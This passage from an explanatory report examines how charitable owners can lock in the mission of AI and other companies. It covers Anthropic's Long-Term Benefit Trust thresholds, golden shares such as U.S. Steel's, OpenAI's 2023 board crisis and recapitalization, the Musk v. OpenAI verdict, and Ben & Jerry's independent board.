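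The conditional seat gives the founders and employees, acting together, one way to overrule the trust. The rules for ending the trust's power determine whether they can also take away its other seats.

### How the trust's power could end

The trust's power depends on the charter, which gives the Class T share its right to elect directors, and on the trust agreement, which determines who the trustees are and what they may do with the share. Changing either document could end the trust's influence.

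The 2023 design included a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected to have more experience and less need to revise the design over time.

That year's charter allowed two ways to change the trust's position until November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T or non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities of both the founders' shares and the preferred stock. After that date, the threshold rose to 85% of the voting power.

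*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post that examined this charter, noted that 75% of the directors also had to approve any amendment that changed the trust's position. This requirement didn't protect the trust while it had one of the five seats, because the other four directors made up 80% of the board. With three seats, the requirement protected it well, because four directors would have had to agree and at least two of them would have been the trust's own choices. The post concluded that the trust would become very hard to weaken by amending the charter, but that the trust agreement might provide an easier way.

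Another post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, made the more general complaint that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. This doubt was reasonable at the time, because nobody outside the company could check who held the votes that counted toward the thresholds or how easily those holders could reach them.

By October 2026 the charter no longer contained that override. It required the trust's consent before Class T could become ordinary stock, as loops found. Delaware law provides similar protection by default, because a class of stock gets its own vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. A merger can sometimes avoid that vote, but the board would have to approve the merger first, and the trust elects most of the board.

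All of this protection depends on the trustees, who give the trust's consent, so anyone who can replace or instruct them can obtain that consent. Press reports before the offering said that holders of 85% of the voting power could remove the trust. This is consistent with the charter if the power to remove the trust comes from the trust agreement, as loops supposed.

The agreement was still secret shortly before the offering. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on October 22 that the trust could fill the board and block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. loops also found signs that the trust is party to an unpublished voting agreement. That agreement might only record who fills which seats, or it might limit whom the trust can appoint.

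Anthropic's filing four days later showed that Class T could end. KSL quotes the company as saying this was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But Anthropic created the trust because it thought such provisions were not enough. On the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker wrote that the structure would be very difficult to change because several parties would have to agree.

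| Source of the rule | What it takes to end or weaken the trust's power | Position after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 charter, until November 2025 | 75% of voting power, or majorities of the founders' shares and preferred stock; also 75% of the board | Expired |
| 2023 charter, after November 2025 | 85% of voting power | Gone from the charter by October 2026 |
| Charter in October 2026, according to loops | The trust's consent and large majorities of several classes | Replaced by the new charter, but Delaware law still gives Class T its own vote on harmful amendments |
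| Press reports before the offering | 85% of voting power removes the trust | Probably still holds, as a term of the trust agreement |
| Final prospectus, according to Zinner | No change to the trust's four seats; extra approval for one | In force |

The 75% figure still given in some accounts of the trust is therefore out of date. The 85% figure is the best available estimate of the threshold for removing the trust without the trustees' consent, but only the trust agreement could confirm it.

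If that 85% threshold still applies, the offering changed who can meet it. The Class A holders have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't reach 85% without the founders. The founders can't reach it alone either. Their Class F share provides 50.1%, and their own Class A shares, perhaps 14% of that class, add about 7 points. They would need another 28 of the 43 points held by other stockholders, or about 65% of those votes.

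These figures assume that the Class F votes count toward the threshold. If the agreement counts only Class A, removing the trust would take 85% of that class. The founders would own almost enough to block the removal, though their stake will shrink as they give shares away. Either way, outside investors would find it very hard to remove the trust while the founders support it. The trustees are most at risk in a dispute where the founders and most investors side against them, for example if the trust's directors blocked a very profitable model that the founders believed was safe.

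### Arguments about whether the trust will work

New investment can't reduce the trust's power, which is the strongest point in its favor. Anthropic sold more than 1.4 billion shares in November 2026, counting the private sale, and the trust still elects four directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees also have no stake whose value they might want to protect.

Defenders also value the trust as a barrier to a takeover. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the problem with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to stockholders. Gadinis said that a public benefit charter is meant to prevent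 this by letting directors consider more than the price. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders would also choose the directors who considered a bid, and the founders' votes could defeat it even if the board approved.

But the trust's power to refuse a bidder is little evidence that it would resist the company's own executives. The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both are plausible, since founders who care about safety would look for trustees who share their concerns, and such trustees might be slow to suspect them.

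The influence the founders gained through the first appointments should fade as trustees choose their own successors. Only Shah remains of the five original trustees. That turnover is reassuring about the trustees' independence, but it puts them at a disadvantage in a long disagreement with the company's experienced executives. All seven founders are still at the company, while the trustees would be mostly new, serve part-time and depend on the company for much of what they know.

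Critics also question whether the trustees know enough about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In its filing, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have, but the four in office in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government post and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

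This criticism has less force if the trustees' job is to find good directors, which takes judgment about people more than technical knowledge. Bernanke has run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions under political pressure, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. But the directors they choose would then need the technical knowledge, and the record on that is mixed. When Anthropic filed to go public, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Christiano.

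The trust has also never had to make a costly decision in public. It has appointed respected directors, but it is not known to have removed one or forced the company to give up a large profit. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that critics think the listing will test the company's commitment to safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

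A lack of open conflict is weak evidence about whether the trust influences the board. Directors may be cautious because they know the trust could replace them, but outsiders would also see no disputes if the trustees simply deferred to management. The empty board seat in 2026 is more troubling, because filling it required finding a candidate but didn't require a confrontation.

Publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement would be easy and would resolve some of these doubts. Stockholders and the public could then see who can dismiss a trustee, what majority can dissolve the trust, and whether the trust has promised to appoint anyone in particular. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic's mission needs mechanisms to put it into effect. The trust is a substantial mechanism of this kind, but investors and the public cannot yet check some of its most important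 terms.

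## Golden shares that can only veto

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust influence their companies mainly by choosing directors. A golden share gives its holder much less influence, only the power to veto certain major decisions, such as a sale of the company. Governments have used golden shares since the 1980s to keep some say over companies they privatized. More recently, a few mission-driven businesses have given golden shares to charities.

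### How a veto share works

To create a golden share, a company usually adds a class of stock to its charter and issues a single share of it. The charter lists the acts that need the holder's written consent, including any change to the list itself.

That last item matters most. Suppose the food charity in the bakery example could veto a sale of the bakery, but not the removal of that veto from the charter. The other stockholders could first vote to remove the veto and then vote to sell the bakery. If the list also covers changes to the veto, they need the charity's consent to remove it.

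The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss organization that holds such shares, describes another version, in which the people running a company have 99% of the control rights and an independent nonprofit has 1%. An ordinary holder of 1% would lose every contested vote, so the nonprofit's power comes from the clause that requires its consent.

Dilution therefore does not affect a golden share, but it does affect the more common way of blocking decisions, owning enough ordinary shares. In Germany, for example, changing a company's articles normally takes 75% of the votes cast, so an owner with more than 25% can block a change. A charity with 30% would lose that power once new shares sold to investors made up more than a sixth of the total. With a golden share, the charity would keep its veto however many new shares the company issued.

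### What it costs founders and investors

Founders and investors lose from a golden share only if the holder blocks a decision they want, or if they drop a plan because they expect a veto. Suppose investors in a $100 billion company see a 10% chance of a takeover bid at a 40% premium, and think the holder would veto half of such bids. Their expected loss is 10% × 50% × $40 billion, or $2 billion, 2% of the company's value. The expected loss from a share that elects directors is harder to estimate, because its holder can influence every large decision the directors make.

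Investors also know this kind of right well, because they often ask for it themselves. Venture capital investors commonly receive "protective provisions", which let them veto mergers, charter changes and similar acts (Thomas 2022, *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*).

There is little evidence on how investors react to golden shares. Thomas found only two American companies that used the full golden share model in 2021: Ziel, a clothing manufacturer, and Creative Action Network, which sells art made for causes. Ziel's founder had already co-founded a 3D-printing company that raised nearly $50 million, yet Ziel seems to have found only three equity investors in about five years. Those who hesitated were worried about having no votes and about making a return, and Ziel planned to repay its investors out of 30% of its cash flow, so we can't infer much from Ziel about how investors would treat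 a veto share in a company that otherwise offered them normal terms.

### Golden shares held by governments

Britain's government made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when it sold companies such as Jaguar, Rolls-Royce and the airport operator BAA. The shares typically stopped any single investor from acquiring more than 15% of the company, and some also protected important assets. Jaguar's golden share was due to expire at the end of 1990, but the government gave it up in 1989, and Ford bought the company for £1.6 billion.

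From 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against several governments' special rights in companies. The court held that a government's power to block takeovers or major decisions could discourage investors from other countries, and so restrict the free movement of capital between member states that European Union law protects. A government can justify such a power on grounds such as public security, but the power must go no further than necessary, follow precise criteria that investors can know in advance, and be open to challenge in court.

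France lost a case over the oil company Elf Aquitaine in 2002 because investors could not tell when the minister would refuse consent. Britain lost over BAA in 2003, despite arguing that the share was an ordinary arrangement under company law. In 2007 the court ruled against Germany's Volkswagen law, which capped any holder's votes at 20% and required an 80% majority for major resolutions. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, so it could block them. Portugal lost over Portugal Telecom in 2010.

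Belgium won because its minister could oppose only certain decisions about strategic gas assets, had to act within strict time limits, and had to give reasons that a court could review. The rulings concern state powers, so a private charity with a golden share would not normally face the same test. The Belgian terms are still a good guide to drafting, because deadlines and clear criteria also make a veto less worrying to investors.

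In the best-known recent example, President Donald Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Cravath, a law firm, cited media reports that the agreement required the government to receive one share of Class G stock (for "gold"), which it cannot sell and which has no economic benefit. Fortune (2025) reported that U.S. Steel would need the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, reincorporate overseas, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close factories. Weil, another law firm, also lists material acquisitions of competing businesses.

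US Steel's charter makes any act without the required consent "null and void", according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. The charter names Trump personally, requiring consent from him or his designee while he is president and from the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belongs to whoever is president, but the charter's wording does not support that.

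U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. It dropped the plan within three months of the takeover, after the government threatened to use its golden share to veto it.

The government's share in U.S. Steel also lets it appoint a director, which goes beyond a veto. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump used this power and named a Commerce Department official to exercise his consent rights. One director cannot run the company but can see its plans early, which a holder with only a veto may not be able to do.

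### Steward-ownership and Ecosia

The charitable version of the golden share is part of the steward-ownership movement, whose supporters want control of a company to stay with people who are committed to its purpose and cannot sell that control for a profit. Triodos' *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes that EU countries have no legal form designed for steward-ownership, so companies adapt existing ones.

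In the American version that Thomas studied, insiders hold the voting stock, investors hold non-voting stock, and a foundation holds the golden share. The foundation can veto a sale or liquidation, a change to the company's public benefit, and changes that would give votes to outsiders or profits to the voting stock. No one at the foundation may be in a position to gain financially from its decisions.

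Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, uses its advertising profits to plant trees and pay for other climate projects. Impact Terms lists it among companies with a 1% golden share that can veto a sale or a change of structure. Its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner, Tim Schumacher, brought in the Purpose Foundation in 2018 and gave up their right to sell the company for a profit or take profits out of it.

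If a larger search company offered Kroll a billion euros for Ecosia, he could not accept without the Purpose Foundation's agreement. According to Thomas, the foundation's charter obliges it to veto an attempted sale. Kroll's successors would face the same limit, even if they did not share his ideals.

Ecosia shows that founders can bind themselves this way and keep running a business. It is weaker evidence for a company that needs large amounts of capital. Ecosia has grown mainly on its own revenue, so investors with billions of dollars at stake have never had a reason to fight its golden share.

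### Patagonia's split between votes and money

Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, chose a different structure in 2022. Its owners, the Chouinard family, put all the voting stock (2% of the total) into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the nonvoting 98% to the Holdfast Collective, a group of climate and conservation nonprofits. The company was worth about $3 billion, and the family expected it to pay Holdfast roughly $100 million a year in profits it did not need to reinvest.

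Neither owner holds a golden share. The trust has every vote, so it can replace the directors as well as block a sale. Its control gap is 98 percentage points. Holdfast receives nearly all the money but has no vote on how much the company pays out, so it could do little except object if the trust's directors decided to reinvest every dollar for ten years.

Anthropic has a similar division between its trust and its Public Benefit Fund, but on very different terms. The Chouinards could give Patagonia away because they owned all of it and it did not need new investors, but most of Anthropic belongs to investors who expect a return.

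### A veto list for an AI company

The usual steward-ownership list would not suit a frontier AI company, because it bars outsiders from owning voting stock and so rules out a conventional public offering. U.S. Steel's list protects factories and jobs. An AI company would need a list that lets it raise money but stops its owners from moving the business beyond the charity's reach. That list would need at least the following items.

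| Act that needs consent | What the term should cover | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or merger | Any merger, any sale of a majority of the votes, and any sale of most of the assets, including those of subsidiaries | A buyer could take control and replace the charter |
| Charter changes | Any change to the golden share, the veto list or the directors' duties, whether by amendment or merger | Stockholders could delete the veto first and sell the company afterwards |
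| New share classes | Any new class that elects directors, has extra votes or has vetoes of its own | An investor could gain control without buying the company |
| Moving models or key assets | Any transfer, exclusive license or pledge of the most capable models, the code that trains them or the computers that run them | The protected company could survive as an empty shell |
| Dropping the public benefit purpose | Any change to the stated benefit, or conversion into an ordinary corporation | Since 2020, Delaware law has let an ordinary majority of the votes do this |

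The words "by merger" in the second row can decide a lawsuit. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights, because the company's charter gave them a vote on changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In 1989, a Delaware court had denied a vote to stockholders whose charter lacked those words.

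Moving the models is the hardest item to draft. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A company can hand over a copy without selling anything. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company that was also a PBC, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Inflection continued to exist, so a veto covering only mergers would not have applied.

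A ban on every transfer would be unworkable, since AI companies routinely store weights on other companies' computers. The list could exempt ordinary hosting and customer access, but require consent whenever an outsider would receive a copy of the weights that it could use independently. It should also require consent for loans secured on the weights, because a lender could seize the weights after a default.

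A golden share covers only what the charter that creates it specifies, so the charter also has to name subsidiaries. Otherwise, the company could move a model into a wholly owned subsidiary and then sell shares in the subsidiary to outsiders. Weil makes a related point about U.S. Steel, where the government's rights do not extend to Nippon Steel's operations abroad.

A clause that makes forbidden acts void is useful but not enough, because a court can cancel a share sale but cannot undo what a rival has learned from a copied model. The company should therefore have to give the holder perhaps 30 days' notice, with the full terms, before it acts. The holder should have to answer by a deadline, as Belgium's minister did, so that it cannot delay a deal indefinitely by not responding.

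The list should probably leave out a veto over bankruptcy. Thomas found that federal courts have sometimes refused to enforce such vetoes because they amount to giving up the right to file, but he thought Delaware courts were unlikely to strike down vetoes over sales and charter changes. Leaving out the bankruptcy veto creates a gap in the golden share's protection, since an insolvent AI company might have to sell its models to pay its creditors.

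Drafters also have to decide how much discretion to give the holder. The Purpose Foundation's duty to refuse any sale makes it predictable and hard to persuade. But an AI company might have a good reason to merge, for example with a rival that is more careful about safety, and a holder with a fixed duty would have to block the merger. A holder free to approve a merger needs much better judgment, and people who want the deal have a reason to lobby it. For an AI company, it seems better to give the holder discretion over mergers and a fixed duty to protect the public benefit purpose.

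### What a veto cannot do

The holder of a golden share can only allow or veto what the company proposes. It cannot order a safety test, hire a researcher or replace a chief executive. OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T shares give stronger rights because their holders can change who makes the decisions.

A golden share's veto doesn't cover most of the choices that determine whether a company keeps to its purpose. Thomas gives the example of a manufacturer that promises to use sustainable materials and then switches to cheaper, dirtier ones. The managers can do that without amending the charter, so the golden shareholder can't veto it. An AI company could likewise cut its safety staff, shorten its tests or release a dangerous model without selling shares or amending its charter.

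A veto over sales would not have protected the social mission of Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, because nobody bought the company. Etsy went public in 2015, and two years later its board replaced the chief executive in response to investors' complaints about slow growth. Etsy later disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission and let its certification as a socially responsible business lapse. Keeping votes away from the investors might have helped, but a veto share alone does not do that.

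A golden share also pays no dividends, so someone has to cover the holder's costs, such as lawyers and technical experts. Thomas warns that a foundation holding golden shares as a service could raise its fees once a company depended on it. The holder may also hesitate to refuse the company if the company is its only source of income. A small endowment at the start would be safer, and its cost would be trivial for a large AI company.

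The holder can still use a veto to bargain. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that U.S. Steel's union began contract talks with some protection against jobs moving overseas, which it would normally have had to negotiate. But the share does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main worries. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said the share would give the union significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president, but was otherwise "a wild card".

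A charity could use its veto to bargain, for example by agreeing to a merger only if the buyer funded independent safety research. That might do a lot of good, but it would also give the charity a reason to approve a bad merger if the buyer offered enough in return.

### Whether any AI company has one

No frontier AI company is known to have given a charity a golden share in this strict sense. OpenAI comes closest, because the OpenAI Foundation's vetoes cover much of the list above, but the share that carries them also lets the Foundation appoint the board. Anthropic's trust relies mainly on its power to elect directors.

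The press often uses the term "golden shares" for the 1% stakes that Chinese state bodies hold in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, two companies that build AI models. The ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board, so it gives its holder more than a veto. Both stakes are also held by a government rather than a charity.

American proposals in 2026 mostly concerned money. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes a reported proposal by Altman that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to a US fund. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of the most important AI companies and pay the public an annual sum, but neither proposal is law.

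A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth tens of billions of dollars, but it would not by itself let its holder block any decision, and new investment would dilute it. According to the American Action Forum, the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies since it acquired its golden share in U.S. Steel. It got that share because Nippon Steel needed the government's approval to take over the company. A charity has no such approval to withhold, so its best chance of getting a golden share is to ask while the founders still control the charter and want to bind their successors.

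## How locks are renegotiated or overridden

As a company's value grows, its other owners gain more from removing a charity's lock, and the gain can reach billions of dollars. Suppose a charity's veto makes the company worth 2% less to them. At a valuation of $1 billion, the veto costs them $20 million, and removing it might cost more than that in lawyers' fees, management time and bad publicity. At $500 billion, the veto costs them $10 billion, which is more than almost any legal bill.

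As a company grows, more people also gain the power to push for changes. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars must find new investors, who can refuse to put in money until it changes its terms. Employees who hold shares can resign if a decision threatens the value of those shares. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, revealed at a 2026 trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A decision that halved the share price would cost him about $15 billion, which would give him a reason to oppose it even if he believed strongly in the nonprofit's mission.

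Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that "unnatural" control or profit rights attract constant attempts to take them away, and that the holder loses in the long run. In the best-known case, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit lost a 2023 dispute that they had the legal power to win, and two years later the nonprofit gave up its claim on the company's largest profits. But it kept the right to appoint the company's board, a right OpenAI had planned to take away.

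### The board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 the nonprofit's board had complete legal control of OpenAI, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, had no vote. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal, as most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

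The employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over quickly. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. An engineer who expected to sell $3 million of stock might have got $1 million at the old price, or nothing if the company broke up. Many employees were also motivated by a belief that the directors, who explained little, had treated Altman unfairly. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if a board halted a dangerous model and explained why.

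The directors could not easily hold out because Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's models and ran the computers the models needed. If OpenAI's staff had joined Microsoft, it could have rebuilt most of the business without buying a share or asking for the nonprofit's consent. The directors would then have had full legal control of a company with almost no employees. Their legal power did win them some concessions. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, Adam D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and Altman accepted the review.

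### Investment that depended on a restructuring

The next challenge came from investors and took much longer. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* dates its start to September 2024, when news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control. The following month, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let investors ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In December, OpenAI published a plan for a PBC to run the business while the nonprofit held shares and ran charitable programs.

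In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. The round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Keeping the old structure could have cost OpenAI $26.6 billion in repayments and lost funding, while it was losing billions of dollars a year.

Funding conditions like these can undo a lock without anyone violating its terms. Once a company depends on the money, its directors can reasonably conclude that they have to approve the change. But OpenAI's directors had also approved the funding terms. A board that wants to escape a lock can accept conditional money and later cite the conditions as its reason to act. A charitable owner could protect itself with a veto over any financing that depends on changes to its rights. That veto would have made little difference at OpenAI,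 because one board governed both the nonprofit and the business.

In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it still intended to remove the profit caps. That September, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and argued that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Investors soon valued the company at $500 billion, of which $100 billion was 20%. The final terms in October gave the nonprofit 26% and a warrant.

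SoftBank went ahead with its investment even though the nonprofit still appointed the board. Investors evidently cared more about the caps than about who chose the directors, so OpenAI could probably have left the nonprofit in control from the start.

### What the nonprofit's old claim was worth

Whether the nonprofit received a fair price depends on the value of what it gave up. Under the capped-profit structure, it had a right to everything left over after investors and staff reached their caps (a residual claim). Brockman once wrote that, if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

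Because it pays only what exceeds the caps, such a claim can be priced like a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a set price. The standard formula for its value today is

V × Φ(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × Φ(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(V ÷ K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

V is the company's value today, and K is the total that investors and staff can take before the nonprofit receives anything. The other symbols mean the same as in the warrant formula. Mowshowitz cites Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps came to about $272 billion. The table uses that figure with a company value of $500 billion, an interest rate of 4.5% and a single payout after ten years. The last column applies the 20% annual increase in the caps that the press reported in 2023.

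| Volatility | Value of the nonprofit's claim if the caps were fixed | Value if the caps rose 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% of the company | 15% of the company |
| 50% | 77% | 40% |
| 70% | 85% | 62% |

In exchange, the nonprofit received about 31% of the company's value, counting the warrant at the figure in its tax filing. If the caps were fixed, it got less than half the value of what it gave up. If they rose 20% a year, the exchange was about fair at a volatility of 42%, but the nonprofit got too little if the company's prospects were more uncertain than that. OpenAI has not published the full terms of the caps, so outsiders can't tell which assumption is closer. Money raised after Levine's estimate would also have increased K and made the old claim worth less.

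Before the deal closed, Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Afterwards he estimated that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, and thought there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion. The lower figure implies that its old claim was worth at least $380 billion, or 76% of the company, which is close to the table's result for fixed caps and 50% volatility. The higher figure is more than the whole company was worth at the time, so it makes sense only at the $1 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was then considering going public.

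His main reason is that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and the nonprofit's old claim would have taken nearly all of that. He quotes an extreme scenario from the journalist Garrison Lovely, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, though he calls the calculation silly. Even a 1% chance of that outcome would add $306 billion to the value of the old claim but only $80 billion to that of a 26% stake, before discounting for time. People who disagree slightly about the odds of a remote outcome can therefore disagree about the price by more than the nonprofit's entire stake is worth.

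### Musk's bid and the case for the price

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the bid, and Taylor said OpenAI was not for sale. Press reports had put the nonprofit's likely compensation under the December plan at about $40 billion. The bid was more than twice that amount, which made the lower figure hard to defend, because a charity's directors are supposed to get fair value for what they give up.

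The bid by Musk's group is weaker evidence about the final terms. It equaled 62% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, but only 37% of the $260 billion pre-money valuation at which SoftBank was negotiating to invest. That 37% was for both the nonprofit's claim and its control, while the October 2025 deal gave the nonprofit 31% and let it keep control. The deal looks reasonable by that comparison, but Musk ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he may have cared more about obstructing the conversion than about offering an accurate price.

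Defenders of the October terms can also argue that the old claim was on a company that might have struggled to raise money. If the old claim was worth a fraction c of the company and the new package is worth a fraction p, the nonprofit gains only if the deal multiplies the company's value by more than c ÷ p. With p at 31%, the company would have to be worth 61% more than without the deal if c was 50%, and about two and a half times as much if c was 77%.

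Five months later, investors in the $122 billion round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment, 46% more than in October. Some of that rise came from better models and higher revenue, and buyers in October probably already expected the restructuring, so nobody can say how much value the deal created. The nonprofit also gained shares it could sell to pay for grants, while its old claim might have paid nothing for many years. Transformer reports that the Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to health research and making society more resilient to AI.

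OpenAI also had to give existing investors something in return for their consent. It needed Microsoft's agreement to change Microsoft's contractual rights. In the October deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and received shares without a cap on its returns.

Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have sold new shares without caps while keeping the caps on money already invested. He doubts that investors who had bought in at valuations below $200 billion would have demanded refunds when the company was worth $500 billion. SoftBank had a similar reason to stay, because it had agreed to invest at a valuation far below $500 billion. This is a good argument against lifting the old caps without getting anything in return, although the $500 billion valuation might have fallen if the restructuring had failed.

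The nonprofit probably had to concede something, but a negotiator who answered only to the nonprofit would probably have held out for more. Instead, its directors, nearly all of whom later joined the new company's board, assured California that the exchange was fair. Mowshowitz is more satisfied with the control rights, and thinks they matter more than the money if the directors use them well. But he warns that owners who give up financial rights tend to lose control rights later.

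### The result of Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. Reuters (2025) reported that California's attorney general declined to join the case, saying Musk had not shown how the suit would benefit the public and appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. When the attorneys general let the recapitalization proceed in October 2025, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

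OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that in January 2026 Musk's only proposed remedy was for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. Shortly before the trial, he asked for any damages to go to the nonprofit instead, and for Altman's removal from the board. The original request shows a danger of relying on donors to enforce a charity's purpose, because the nonprofit would have lost most of its wealth if Musk had won the full amount.

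On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the finding defeated both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors therefore did not consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him.

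No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reported that the judge suggested he would have difficulty, because the deadline for his suit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Such appeals often take more than a year, so a ruling may well come after OpenAI's planned public offering in the first half of 2027.

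The verdict could matter for other charities whose companies change in stages. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took billions from Microsoft over the next four years and removed the caps in 2025. If a donor waits to see whether the early steps do any harm, the time limit for suing may pass before the largest transfer.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, is protected by a contract instead of a special share. When Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission and brand integrity. Unilever kept authority over finances and operations, and could choose the chief executive after consulting the board.

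Many controversial decisions involve both the social mission and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories, a decision the board considered part of its social mission. Unilever treated sales as an operational matter, and in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee. The board sued, failed to get a court order blocking the deal, and settled.

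The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped Ben & Jerry's from speaking out about Gaza. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, over the company's activism and without proper consultation. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September, saying that the promised independence was gone.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the dispute. Magnum limited members of the independent board to nine years of service, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. Many companies have similar limits, but this one removed leading critics of the owner while their lawsuit was pending. The conflict continued into 2026.

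The contract has given Ben & Jerry's independent directors a right to sue and a public platform, which is more than most acquired companies have. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and the owner can block a statement or replace an executive in a day. The OpenAI Foundation is in a much stronger position because it chooses the company's directors. Its safety committee looks more like the Ben & Jerry's board, since it relies on a contract to exercise its authority over a subject that the charter does not define.

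### xAI's change of status

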